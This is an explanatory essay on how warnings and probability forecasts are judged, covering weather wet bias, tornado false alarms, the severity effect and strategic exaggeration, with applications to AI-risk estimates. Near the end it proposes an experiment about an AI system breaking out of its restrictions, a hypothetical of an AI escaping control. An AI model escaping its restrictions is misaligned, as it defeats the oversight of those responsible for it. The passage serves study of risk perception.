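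The same thing happens with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that was best over all quarters did worse than a simpler one when the researchers counted only the tenth or so of quarters with the weakest growth. When they counted only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

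Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, concluded that a correct prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. In the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters, those who predicted extreme outcomes more accurately tended to be less accurate overall. People who often make extreme forecasts will be right some of the time, simply because extreme events do happen.

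A forecaster who knows how the public will judge her has a reason to exaggerate. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out, nobody checks her forecast if the catastrophe doesn't come, and she gets the credit if it does. Honest forecasters look timid by comparison. Similarly, a shop manager who checks the sales forecast on days when strawberries sell out by midday will usually find that it was too low, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated over the year.

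Grading every forecast, including those for days when nothing happened, avoids the bias. Checking calibration is also safe, because it sorts forecasts by what the forecaster said, and the bias comes from sorting them by what happened. In the simulation, proper scoring rules applied to all the cases again ranked the perfect forecaster first, even when the rules gave extra weight to the extremes.

### Judging people who warn about AI

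Suppose a researcher warns that a new AI model is dangerous, but the company releases it and nothing bad happens. Her false alarm is only weak evidence of poor judgment. She might be a skilled warner, like the inspector who set his criterion at 0, who warns about 93% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones. Or she might have no skill and warn about everything. A false alarm is twice as likely from the unskilled warner, so it doubles the odds that she is one. If the model had caused a disaster, her correct warning would also have been slightly more likely from the unskilled warner (100% against 93%), so being right once would not have been evidence of good judgment.

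How strongly a run of false alarms suggests an indiscriminate warner depends on the skilled warner's criterion. If she would warn about half of safe models, ten false alarms in a row, each about a separate safe model, would favour the indiscriminate warner by about a thousand to one. If her criterion were at −1, because she thought a missed danger would be terrible, her d′ would still be 1.5, but she would warn about 84% of safe models. The same run would then favour the indiscriminate warner by less than six to one. So it is more useful to ask which models she was not worried about. If she passed some models as safe and the trouble came mostly from the others, she can tell safe models from dangerous ones.

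No such record exists for predictions of human extinction, and scoring them would instead favour low probabilities, because people can only score the predictions if they have survived. After a year without a catastrophe, someone who had put the chance for that year at 10% has a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better, and someone who had said 0.1% has a score of 0.000001, though both thought a quiet year was likely. Lerch and colleagues found a similar effect when they weighted scores towards extremes that never occurred in the data. The forecaster who gave those extremes less probability scored better, even when the other's forecast was closer to the truth.

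Forecasts of nearer events can provide some evidence of forecasters' skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined the forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, subject experts and superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially superforecasters, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. This is a reason to discount confident claims from either group that AI will develop slowly. It is weaker evidence about who is right on extinction, because someone who predicts test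 scores well may still be bad at predicting what powerful systems will do.

Someone who warns of disasters is easier to judge if she states how likely she must think a disaster is before she raises the alarm. If her threshold is a 1% chance and her estimates are well calibrated, as many as 99 of every 100 warnings may be false alarms. Anyone who wants fewer warnings from her would have to argue that 1% is too low a threshold, and the false alarms would not settle that.

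## Do weather services warn too often, and do people stop listening?

Weather forecasters issue thousands of forecasts a day and learn within hours or days how each one turned out. Their records can show whether people who warn others exaggerate the odds, and what they lose by trying to raise fewer false alarms. It is harder to tell whether the public stops listening.

### The wet bias

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared hourly rainfall records with the rain forecasts that The Weather Channel, a commercial American broadcaster, published online for 42 US cities between November 2004 and January 2006. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. The company made that forecast 4,930 times, and it rained on about 270 of those occasions. If the forecasts had been calibrated,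 it would have rained on about 986.

This tendency to forecast too much rain is called the wet bias, and it was much stronger in the warmer half of the year.

| Same-day forecasts | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| October to March | 21.0% | 18.1% |
| April to September | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| Whole period | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The bias was concentrated in the low numbers. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% could be taken at face value.

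Bickel and Kim suggest that the cause was the way the company produced its forecasts. A more popular explanation is that the company was being cautious on purpose, since people who get soaked on a "dry" day complain more than people who carry an umbrella for nothing. The company's forecasters changed a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of typing in a probability, and software then adjusted the probability to fit. The software counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast and seemed to treat all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent.

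The numbers fit the software explanation better than a simple version of the caution explanation, in which forecasters weighted a missed rainy day more heavily than a false alarm. To turn a credence of 5.5% into a report of 20%, they would have had to multiply the odds by about 4.3. The same weighting would turn a credence of 40% into a report of 74%, but high forecasts weren't badly inflated. The data can't rule out that forecasters inflated only the low numbers.

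Whatever its cause, the bias changes decisions only for people whose threshold for acting lies between the real chance and the stated one. For example, it affects someone who would cancel a picnic at a 10% chance of rain only if the real chance is below 10% and the forecast gives 10% or more.

The human forecasters did more good than harm. They rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, and those forecasts were much worse. The computer gave a 60% chance of rain in about a quarter of its eight-day forecasts. Its Brier score, a measure of error, was 12% higher than if it had given the base rate every time.

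The US National Weather Service did not share the bias to the same degree. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million rain forecasts from the Weather Service, The Weather Channel and another company, CustomWeather, for the two years from November 2008. The Weather Service had the best day-ahead forecasts of the three, but its three-day forecasts put the chance of rain about six percentage points too low on average. By then, rain followed The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts for California and Nevada 16% of the time, although that figure covers forecasts made at least a day ahead and is not directly comparable with the earlier 5.5%. These results do not show how today's phone apps perform.

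### Tornado warnings

A forecaster watching a storm has to decide whether there is enough evidence to issue a tornado warning, which tells people in the storm's path to take shelter. The two usual measures of warning accuracy are the probability of detection, which is the share of tornadoes that had a warning, and the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, tracked both measures from 1986 to 2016. They counted a tornado as detected only if the warning came before touchdown.

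| Year | Warned before touchdown | Warned after touchdown | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1996 | 51% | 8% | 41% |
| 2006 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

The detection rate rose for two decades, while the false alarm ratio fell slowly to about 75% in 2008–2011. Detection rose partly because discrimination improved and partly because forecasters began to warn on weaker evidence in the late 1990s. The better discrimination probably came from new radars that the Weather Service installed in the early 1990s. Detection dropped sharply in 2012.

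Brooks and Correia attribute the drop to a higher criterion, meaning that forecasters wanted stronger evidence before issuing a warning. In spring 2011 tornadoes had killed hundreds of Americans, including more than 150 in Joplin, Missouri, and official reviews afterwards called for fewer false alarms. The false alarm ratio then fell, whereas a loss of skill would be expected to produce more false alarms as well as more missed tornadoes. A slight change in the mix of weak and strong tornadoes accounts for less than a tenth of the drop. Performance did not shift in 2012 for severe thunderstorm warnings, where nobody had pressed for fewer false alarms. More tornado warnings also came after the tornado had touched down, which is consistent with a higher criterion.

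Besides the change in criterion, warnings became shorter, typically lasting 30 minutes instead of 45, and Brooks and Correia think this also lowered detection.

An example illustrates the drawback of a higher criterion. They assume that one in ten of the storms forecasters seriously consider produces a tornado, though they admit that the figure is arbitrary. At that rate, 100 out of 1,000 such storms produce tornadoes. The example also uses a d′ of 1.2, which is within the range they estimate for 2008–2011.

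| Criterion | Tornadoes warned | Tornadoes missed | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 65 | 35 | 187 | 74% |
| Higher | 50 | 50 | 104 | 68% |

The higher criterion avoids 83 false alarms and misses 15 more tornadoes. The false alarm ratio, the figure that officials and journalists quote, falls by only about seven percentage points, while detection falls by fifteen. Whether the higher criterion is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which these percentages don't measure. The lower criterion amounts to warning when the chance of a tornado passes about 13%, which makes sense if warning people of a real tornado does about seven times as much good as a false alarm does harm. The higher one amounts to warning at about 19%, which makes sense if the ratio is between four and five. Brooks and Correia knew of no work estimating these benefits and harms.

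The extra misses after 2011 were mostly weak tornadoes, rated 0 or 1 on a damage scale that runs from 0 to 5. For years, forecasters had been giving advance warning of about 90% of tornadoes rated 3. The average lead time for tornadoes with advance warning also fell, from 18.8 minutes to 15.6. That may matter less than it seems, because an earlier study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that lead times beyond about 15 minutes save few or no additional lives.

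### The latest official figures

*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), the most recent official evaluation, covers the years up to fiscal 2022. The Weather Service currently aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, keep the false alarm ratio at or below 71%, and give at least 13 minutes' notice. It met the false alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years from 2011, but it has met neither of the other two since 2011. NOAA's dataset *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* includes detection rates of 57%, 58% and 61% in years when the goal was 72%.

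These figures are not directly comparable with Brooks and Correia's. Since October 2007 the official detection rate has been the average share of a tornado's duration covered by a warning, so a tornado with a warning issued halfway through counts as partly detected. The official lead time is also averaged over every minute of the tornado. For one tornado near Dallas in 2022, the warning came seven minutes after touchdown, but the official lead time was still 2.65 minutes. The Weather Service has met its lead-time goal for tornadoes rated 3 or higher since 2008, but these are so rare that the overall average does not show this.

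Bewley and colleagues could not establish why detection fell after 2011, though they cite the higher criterion as a possible explanation. Forecasters may also lack the skill to meet both goals at once, and may have to miss one to meet the other. Under the assumptions of the worked example, detecting 72% of tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 71% takes a d′ of about 1.44, but Brooks and Correia estimate that forecasters' d′ was between 1 and 1.35 before the drop.

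Canada warns of an even smaller share of its tornadoes. According to the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025), 36% of the tornadoes documented there in 2023 and 2024 had a warning, below the target of 50%. That may reflect a higher threshold for issuing warnings rather than less skill.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Forecasters worry that people who have sheltered from several tornadoes that never came will ignore the next warning, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. If this effect is strong, a false alarm does much more harm than sending people to the basement for half an hour, and the threshold for issuing a warning should be higher. The Weather Service has not always been worried. In 2005, when it was missing its target for false alarms, it pointed to surveys in which emergency managers and journalists had said they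 would tolerate more of them in exchange for longer lead times and better detection.

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings comes from casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes did more harm in places with a higher false alarm ratio. A rise of one standard deviation in the local ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also estimated that false alarms and lead times affect casualties about equally, so the Weather Service could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse. On that estimate, its criterion for issuing warnings was roughly right before 2012.

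However, places with a high false alarm ratio differ in other ways. Tornadoes there may be harder to forecast, which would make warnings worse generally, and people may die because of poor warnings even though they take every one seriously. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for other influences on casualties, but this kind of study can't show whether anyone ignored a warning, or why.

For *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents of a tornado-prone region and compared their answers with the Weather Service's archives. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical warning. Residents' opinions about accuracy partly reflected how accurate the warnings had been where they lived.

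Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to take protective action. But the actual ratio did not predict what people thought it was, and people disagreed widely about what counted as a false alarm. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to shelter.

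Some of this disagreement probably arises because the studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while Ripberger and colleagues recorded what people said they would do in an imaginary emergency. Lim and colleagues surveyed only the Southeast, where people live with frequent warnings and may respond differently from people in the Plains. They also found, surprisingly, that people who reported more false alarms were more cautious. Someone who goes to the basement for every warning has more occasion to notice that nothing happened, so caution may lead people to report more false alarms, rather than the reverse.

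The official ratio is also a poor measure of what people experience. If a tornado touches down in a field ten miles from a family in the warned area, the Weather Service counts the warning as correct, even though the family spent half an hour in a cupboard and saw nothing. This could explain why people's impressions don't match the county's figures, but it makes it harder to explain why those figures would affect behaviour, as Trainor and colleagues found they did.

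An experiment avoids many of these problems because the researchers control how many false alarms each person sees. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide, over many simulated nights, whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Volunteers paid a small amount to treat the roads and a large penalty if they didn't and it froze. They saw temperature forecasts and advice from a decision aid, which gave some of them more false alarms than others. Many false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, but slightly reducing the number made no significant difference to how often they followed it or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions.

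The effect of giving the probability makes sense under the cost-loss rule. Someone who hears only "treat the roads" and then sees a mild night has reason to think the advice was wrong. If she also heard that the chance of frost was 30%, she should have expected a mild night, and the advice may still have been right. She can also see when her own threshold for acting differs from the adviser's. However, the volunteers were managing imaginary roads and learned the outcome at once, so residents deciding whether to wake their children at 3 a.m. may not behave like them.

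These studies make a cry-wolf effect likely but don't establish how large it is. They don't show that a modest cut in false alarms would make people noticeably more willing to act, and the 2012 change achieved a modest cut while causing many more missed tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has no data on how the public responds to its warnings, and that a survey it planned to run would not have measured this.

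### Putting likelihood and severity on separate axes

Many weather services have begun to warn people about the effects of the weather as well as the weather itself. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, promotes these impact-based warnings and has designed a grid for them. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) describes the grid, whose rows give the likelihood of the impact (very low, low, medium or high) and whose columns give its severity (minimal, minor, significant or severe). A forecaster picks one cell, and its colour, from green to red, gives the level of the warning.

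In principle the grid keeps the odds and the stakes separate, as a careful forecaster should, but the colour merges them again. In Britain's version, a yellow warning may mean that minor disruption is likely, or that severe damage is possible but unlikely. Suppose a concert organiser would lose 20 by cancelling. If there is a 70% chance of gusts that would cost her 5, she should go ahead, since the expected loss is 3.5. If there is a 5% chance of winds that would bring down the stage and cost her 1,000, she should cancel, since the expected loss is 50. Both warnings could be yellow, so she needs to know which cell the forecaster picked.

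There is little evidence on whether users benefit. In a New Zealand survey experiment, Potter and colleagues (2018) compared a warning that described impacts with a conventional one about the same imaginary storm. The impact-based warning made people more concerned and better informed about what might happen, but no more likely to say that they would take protective action. The experiment did not test whether readers distinguish the two axes of the grid. LeClerc and Joslyn's result is a reason to expect that stating the likelihood separately would help, especially as a number, but their volunteers saw no grid.

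The grid also relies on forecasters judging likelihood and impact independently. If a forecaster picks a higher likelihood because the impact would be severe, the severity counts twice. Liefgreen and colleagues found that many of the forecasters they tested in Southeast Asia do this.

### Warnings that no record can check

Almost everything known about the wet bias comes from comparing many forecasts with what happened. If one forecaster puts the daily chance of rain at 20% and another at 5.5%, 14 dry days in a row favour the second by about ten to one. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, it would take about 254 years without a catastrophe to favour the second by the same margin. Readers who know that it used to rain 5.5% of the time when The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance can correct for the bias. Nobody has a record from which to correct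 an inflated probability of extinction, so that inflation does more lasting damage.

Forecasters can also change their threshold for issuing warnings after a bad year and see the consequences in the next few seasons, as they did after Joplin. Anyone deciding when to warn about an unprecedented catastrophe has to set the threshold in advance, by estimating the harm from a false alarm and from a missed warning.

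Forecasters face a trade-off between false alarms and missed disasters whether or not they have a track record, and they can state likelihood and severity separately without one.

The evidence on public response applies less well to AI. The tornado studies involve people who have lived through many warnings, each taking less than an hour of their time. Heeding a warning about AI might require a government to accept years of delay, and people may tire of the warning long before anyone can tell whether it was a false alarm. Simmons and Sutter's estimates can't be used to predict how many false alarms about AI the public would tolerate.

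## Do people judge a disaster more likely because it would be worse?

People often do, typically by a few percentage points. Psychologists call this the severity effect, and they disagree about whether people believe the higher number or only report it. The effect is hard to isolate in everyday life because terrible events are usually rarer than mild ones and get more press coverage. The cleanest experiments therefore show everyone the same odds and change only the consequences.

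### The poisoned orchard

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, used a picture of an orchard to test whether people judge a worse outcome more likely. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), gives the details and adds two experiments that the article left out. Online volunteers saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count quickly. Each cell stood for an apple tree, and yellow cells were trees with bad fruit. Some volunteers read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and others that they were merely sour. Everyone estimated the chance that the farmer's young daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random. Both groups judged the same three grids, in which yellow cells made up less than 5%, half, or more than 90% of the total.

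The volunteers who had read about poison gave higher estimates. Harris's test statistics imply an average gap of about five percentage points among the 73 people analysed. The gap was about three points in a repeat with 100 people, and about three in another with 227 people that used new colours and new proportions of bad trees. The gaps were small, but the story was plainly invented and the volunteers had nothing to lose.

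The effect did not appear in a different story. A bomber is running out of fuel and the pilot has to drop a bomb, which will land somewhere inside a circle on a map. It will explode if it hits land but not if it hits the river. Some volunteers were told the land was a crowded city and others that it was empty fields, but the two groups gave about the same estimates. This was true in the original version, with 61 people, and in a version with a grid drawn over the map, with 110.

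Harris thought control explained the difference. No estimate can change where the bomb lands, but the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, so an estimate that is too low might lead to her death, while one that is too high would do little harm. To test this, Harris told another 192 people about the poisonous apples. Some read that the farmer could do nothing more. Others read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which might itself hurt his daughter, and wanted their estimate to help him choose. The people advising on the fence gave estimates about three points higher. Those who read that the farmer could do nothing more gave almost the same estimates as the earlier volunteers who had read about sour apples.

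In the last experiment, 205 people estimated the chance that debris from air force training flights would fall on land that was either a crowded town or a wasteland. They gave higher estimates for the town when the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for their opinion, but not when it had no other airspace to use. Harris predicted this pattern, but the support is weaker than it sounds because the standard test of whether control changed the size of the severity effect was not significant. A test of the exact pattern Harris had predicted was significant. The bomber experiments were also so small that they would often miss a three-point gap.

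### What "a slight chance" means

Doctors and officials often describe risks in words, so their listeners have to supply the numbers. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, describes a study in which people said what probability "a slight chance" meant. Most gave a higher number for a slight chance of stomach trouble than for a slight chance of skin cancer, which looks like the opposite of judging an outcome more likely because it is worse.

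But stomach trouble is much more common than skin cancer, and people use the base rate to interpret a vague phrase. For example, they take "likely" to mean a higher probability for rain in London than for rain in Cairo. People who thought they were equally likely to get either illness gave the higher number to a slight chance of skin cancer, so the difference in base rates had hidden the severity effect. The same problem undermines a 2003 experiment by Patt and Schrag, which also found lower numbers for worse events.

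Researchers can separate the effect of severity from that of base rates by keeping the event the same and changing its consequences. In a 2011 experiment by Harris and Corner, people read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They took this to mean a higher probability if the rise would submerge an island than if high cliffs protected it. The cliffs don't affect how often the sea rises, so the base rate can't explain the difference.

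### Forecasters who inflate without noticing

Weather forecasters have far more practice with probabilities than most people. Liefgreen and colleagues tested 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia, 150 in a pilot study and 213 in a larger one. Participants read the numerical chance of a particular impact, such as flood damage, and then chose a cell on the warning grid. The grid had separate columns for severity, so they didn't need to use the likelihood rows to show how bad the impact would be. The table shows where they still chose higher likelihood rows for worse impacts with the same stated chance.

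| Country | Pilot study | Main study | Share of main-study participants who rated severe impacts as more likely overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | No (113 people) | Yes (84) | 61% |
| Philippines | Yes (37) | No (32) | 47% |
| Malaysia | not included | No (23) | 52% |
| Vietnam | not included | Yes (74) | 79% |

The shares for the Philippines and Malaysia are not evidence of a bias, since about half of a group with no bias could end up on that side by chance. Indonesia and the Philippines also swapped places between the two studies, perhaps partly because participants did not always see the impacts as the researchers intended. When Liefgreen and colleagues used each person's own rating of severity, worse impacts went with higher likelihood rows in every country in both studies. The Malaysian and Philippine participants did not take the survey in their first language, which may also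 have affected the results. The Indonesian pilot group, recruited partly through a meteorology college, had a median age of 21, so many of its members may have had little experience of issuing warnings.

A forecaster might reasonably choose a higher row for a severe impact. Severe impacts are rarer than minor ones, so "high" may just mean "high for something this rare". A 40% chance, for example, is high for an event that usually has a 20% chance and low for one that usually has a 60% chance. Liefgreen and colleagues say the effect of severity persisted in unpublished work that controlled for base rates.

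The main study also asked participants to translate finished warnings back into numerical probabilities. On average they gave higher numbers when the impact was severe, although the difference was not significant in the Philippines, so they did not correct for the inflation that many of them had just introduced. If a severe impact moves a warning from "low" to "medium", and a reader then assigns "medium" a higher probability because the impact is severe, severity has raised the estimate twice before she considers what she has to lose.

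Few participants seemed to know they were doing this. When shown two ways of filling in the grid, only 17% to 32% in each country chose the one that raised the likelihood for a severe impact. How often they said they would do this was also unrelated to what they had done earlier.

### Belief or report?

Weber, like Harris, explains the severity effect by asymmetric loss. If a doctor tells a patient she has a slight chance of skin cancer, and she takes this to mean too low a number, she may skip check-ups that would save her life. If she takes it to mean too high a number, she has some unnecessary tests. People therefore lean towards the less harmful mistake, just as a forecaster might weight a missed disaster more heavily than a false alarm. On this account, the effect should disappear when both mistakes are equally harmful, and reverse when an overestimate does more harm.

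The same leaning occurs with quantities that are not probabilities. In a 1979 experiment, people estimated the "true" value of a used car from several valuations. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low valuations, and those acting for the seller to the high ones. In Weber's example, a mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. If the mechanic's opinion gets 70% of the weight, the average is $2,150, but a buyer might settle on $2,025 and a seller on $2,275.

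Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) suggested politeness as the explanation instead. If a friend tells you that your bad breath is "possibly" why people avoid you, you can guess that "possibly" means "almost certainly". The worse the news, the more likely the listener is to think the speaker is being tactful and to raise the probability. This may well happen in a doctor's surgery, but it can't explain the orchard result, because volunteers there judged a picture and nobody was breaking bad news. It also implies that people who give warnings will soften them for severe events, whereas the Southeast Asian participants more often did the reverse.

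A third possibility is that bad outcomes really do seem more likely. Vosgerau (2010) argued that people mistake their arousal about high stakes for a sign that the event will happen. Harris, Corner and Hahn disagree, concluding that estimates are "not intrinsically biased by utilities", meaning by how good or bad the outcome is. Their main evidence is that estimates did not rise for the helpless farmer, although his daughter's death would be just as terrible as in the version with the fence. If badness alone raised estimates, it should have raised them in both versions. Harris adds that fear is a poor explanation, because people usually feel more fear when they have less control, yet the estimates were higher when the farmer could still act.

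The fact that the effect depends on control does not show that people kept their beliefs separate from their reports. A volunteer might privately think the chance is 50% and tell the farmer 53% to be safe. But Weber suggests that people may start from a first guess and then imagine more ways it could be too low than too high, because they fear the consequences of underestimating. In that case the asymmetric loss has changed what they believe. Either process could produce an effect that appears only when someone can act on the estimate.

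The control account also does not easily explain a later experiment. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), Harris, de Molière and colleagues described a game to 200 people at University College London. A player draws a counter four times from a bag of six, one of which is red, and replaces it after each draw. In some versions a player who drew the red counter at least once would lose £5, and in others nothing happened. Nobody could use an estimate of the chance of drawing red to prevent it, so asymmetric loss gives no obvious reason to inflate the estimate. Yet the average estimate was 45.7% when money was at stake and 37.2% when it wasn't. A second version with 189 people did not repeat the result, and Harris and colleagues attributed the difference to chance.

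Their game also shows that the higher estimate can be the more accurate one. The true chance of drawing the red counter at least once is about 52%, so people with money at stake were closer to the truth. In another of their experiments, volunteers estimated the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four rolls of a die. The average answer was 23% and the true chance is 13%, so there anything that raised the estimate made it less accurate. A severity effect is a difference between two groups, and one needs other evidence to know which group is closer to the truth.

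Paying people for accuracy with a proper scoring rule would help to separate what they believe from what they report. If the gap closed, they had probably been adjusting their answers. If it stayed, the severity had probably changed what they believed. The Southeast Asian results slightly favour the second explanation, because participants who were turning warnings into numbers had nobody to persuade, and most of those who raised the likelihood did not think of it as their policy. But people can also guard against their own mistakes without noticing, so these results don't settle the question.

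### Ignoring the probability

Some people react strongly to a possible disaster without judging it more likely. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotions about an outcome, they focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. For example, after a plane crash that may have been terrorism, some people stop flying even though they agree that the risk is tiny.

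In Sunstein's example, someone who dislikes risk might pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. But if she would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss, she is making a mistake, because her price hasn't changed even though the expected loss has fallen from 90 cents to less than one cent.

Taking the same action at a 1% and a 10% chance of disaster doesn't show that someone is neglecting probability. If her threshold for acting is below 1%, she should act in both cases. A better test is the most she would pay for a precaution. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that removes the danger entirely is worth up to ten times as much at 10% as at 1%. If she would pay about the same in both cases, she is neglecting the probability, unless she has already reached the limit of what she can afford.

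Sunstein argues that strong emotions make large differences in probability matter much less to people than they should, but he does not claim that people ignore those differences entirely. He also expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what they lose by neglecting it. Frequent flyers, for instance, are willing to spend less money and waiting time to reduce the small risk of an air disaster. Neglecting probability can also lead people to treat a real danger as nonexistent, even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) concentrate on overreaction and argue that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of measures to reduce it.

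The two errors need different remedies. Better evidence about the odds may help someone who overestimates a risk because the outcome frightens her, but it will do little for someone who already accepts that flying is safe and still won't board the plane.

### Are people too optimistic instead?

Another well-known claim is that people underestimate the chance of bad events, at least for themselves. Psychologist Daniel Kahneman called optimism "the most significant of the cognitive biases". Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people compare their own chance of, say, heart disease with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). If the average answer is below zero, researchers conclude that the group is too optimistic, since not everyone can be safer than average.

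Harris and colleagues point out that a group can appear optimistic even when nobody in it is mistaken. Suppose 6% of people will get lung cancer and everyone knows their own future. The 6% circle +3. The other 94% are slightly safer than average, so they circle −1. The group's average is −0.76, which looks like optimism. To balance the others, the 6% would have to circle almost +16, but the scale stops at +3.

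If that is the explanation, people should also look pessimistic about rare good events, because most of them won't experience those either. Harris and colleagues tested this by asking 102 students to rate their chances of experiencing 40 events, compared with average, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students rated themselves less likely than average to experience bad events (−0.32), but also less likely to experience good ones (−0.46). An event's frequency explained 58% of the variation between events, and its desirability explained none.

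In four more experiments, the researchers gave people the same odds and asked about either themselves or someone else. In one, 95 students looked at a grid of hospital beds and estimated the chance that they, or a student called Sarah, would get a bed with a deadly virus. People did not think a bad outcome was less likely for themselves than for others in any of the four experiments. Two of them, including the counter game, showed a severity effect.

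These results count against comparative optimism, the belief that one is safer than other people. They don't rule out that people are too hopeful about the world in general. Comparative optimism also has little bearing on estimates of human extinction, because extinction would kill the person making the estimate along with everyone else.

### What this can say about AI

None of these experiments tested judgments about AI. They give a reason to suspect that some people's p(doom) is higher because the outcome would be so terrible, but they can't establish how much higher. In the counter game, the stakes raised the average estimate by 8.5 percentage points, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.4. Someone who would otherwise say 1% would say 9.5% if the severity effect adds points, but 1.4% if it multiplies odds. The experiment doesn't show which would happen at such low probabilities,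 and the effect of a £5 loss is a poor guide to how people judge the risk of human extinction.

The loss account gives reason to expect a larger effect with AI. Liefgreen and colleagues argue that forecasters should adjust more for asymmetric loss when they are less sure of the probability, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is less certain than one displayed as a grid of coloured cells. But the adjustment can also be downward. They note that a red weather warning is so expensive and disruptive that forecasters might understate the likelihood to avoid issuing one. An official whose estimate could halt a profitable industry, or a scientist who fears looking foolish, might likewise understate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks that nothing can prevent a catastrophe has no such reason to adjust in either direction.

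Nor can anyone use an average from these experiments to correct a particular researcher's estimate. Her reasons have to be judged on their merits.

An experiment on AI could copy the orchard experiment. Volunteers would see the same test results for an AI system and estimate the chance that it will break out of its restrictions on its next run. Some would read that a breakout would shut down a hospital's computers, and others that it would delete a few practice files. Half of each group would read that the developer would use their estimate to decide whether to go ahead with the run, and the other half that the run had already started and could not be stopped. If the threat to the hospital raised estimates only among people advising the developer, the result would favour the loss account. If it raised them in both halves, the result would favour the explanation that people's beliefs had changed,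 and paying some volunteers for accuracy would test that further.

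## Have campaigners and AI companies overstated the danger to win caution?

The severity effect can raise a person's estimate without her noticing. In strategic exaggeration, a person deliberately states a higher probability than she believes in order to get others to act. A researcher exaggerates strategically if she privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% but tells a parliamentary committee 20% because she thinks they would ignore 2%. A colleague who says 20% and believes it is mistaken if the evidence supports only 2%, but he is not exaggerating strategically.

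To show that someone exaggerated the danger on purpose, a critic needs evidence of what that person believes. The best evidence would be a lower figure she gave in private, in an email, a bet or a confidential forecast, for the same event over the same period. Someone who tells a newspaper there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and tells a friend there is a 2% chance of extinction by 2036 has not contradicted herself, because the two figures cover different events and periods. A motive to exaggerate is not enough, because people who warn honestly of disasters also want action. A decade without a disaster is not enough either, because someone who sincerely gave a 10% chance of disaster in that decade also gave a 90% chance of none. Behaviour is weak evidence too, since a researcher who says 20% and still pays into a pension may want an income in case there is no catastrophe.

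### Honest or effective?

In 1989, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described to *Discover* magazine the temptation to overstate danger. He said scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which takes public support and media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and mention few of their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

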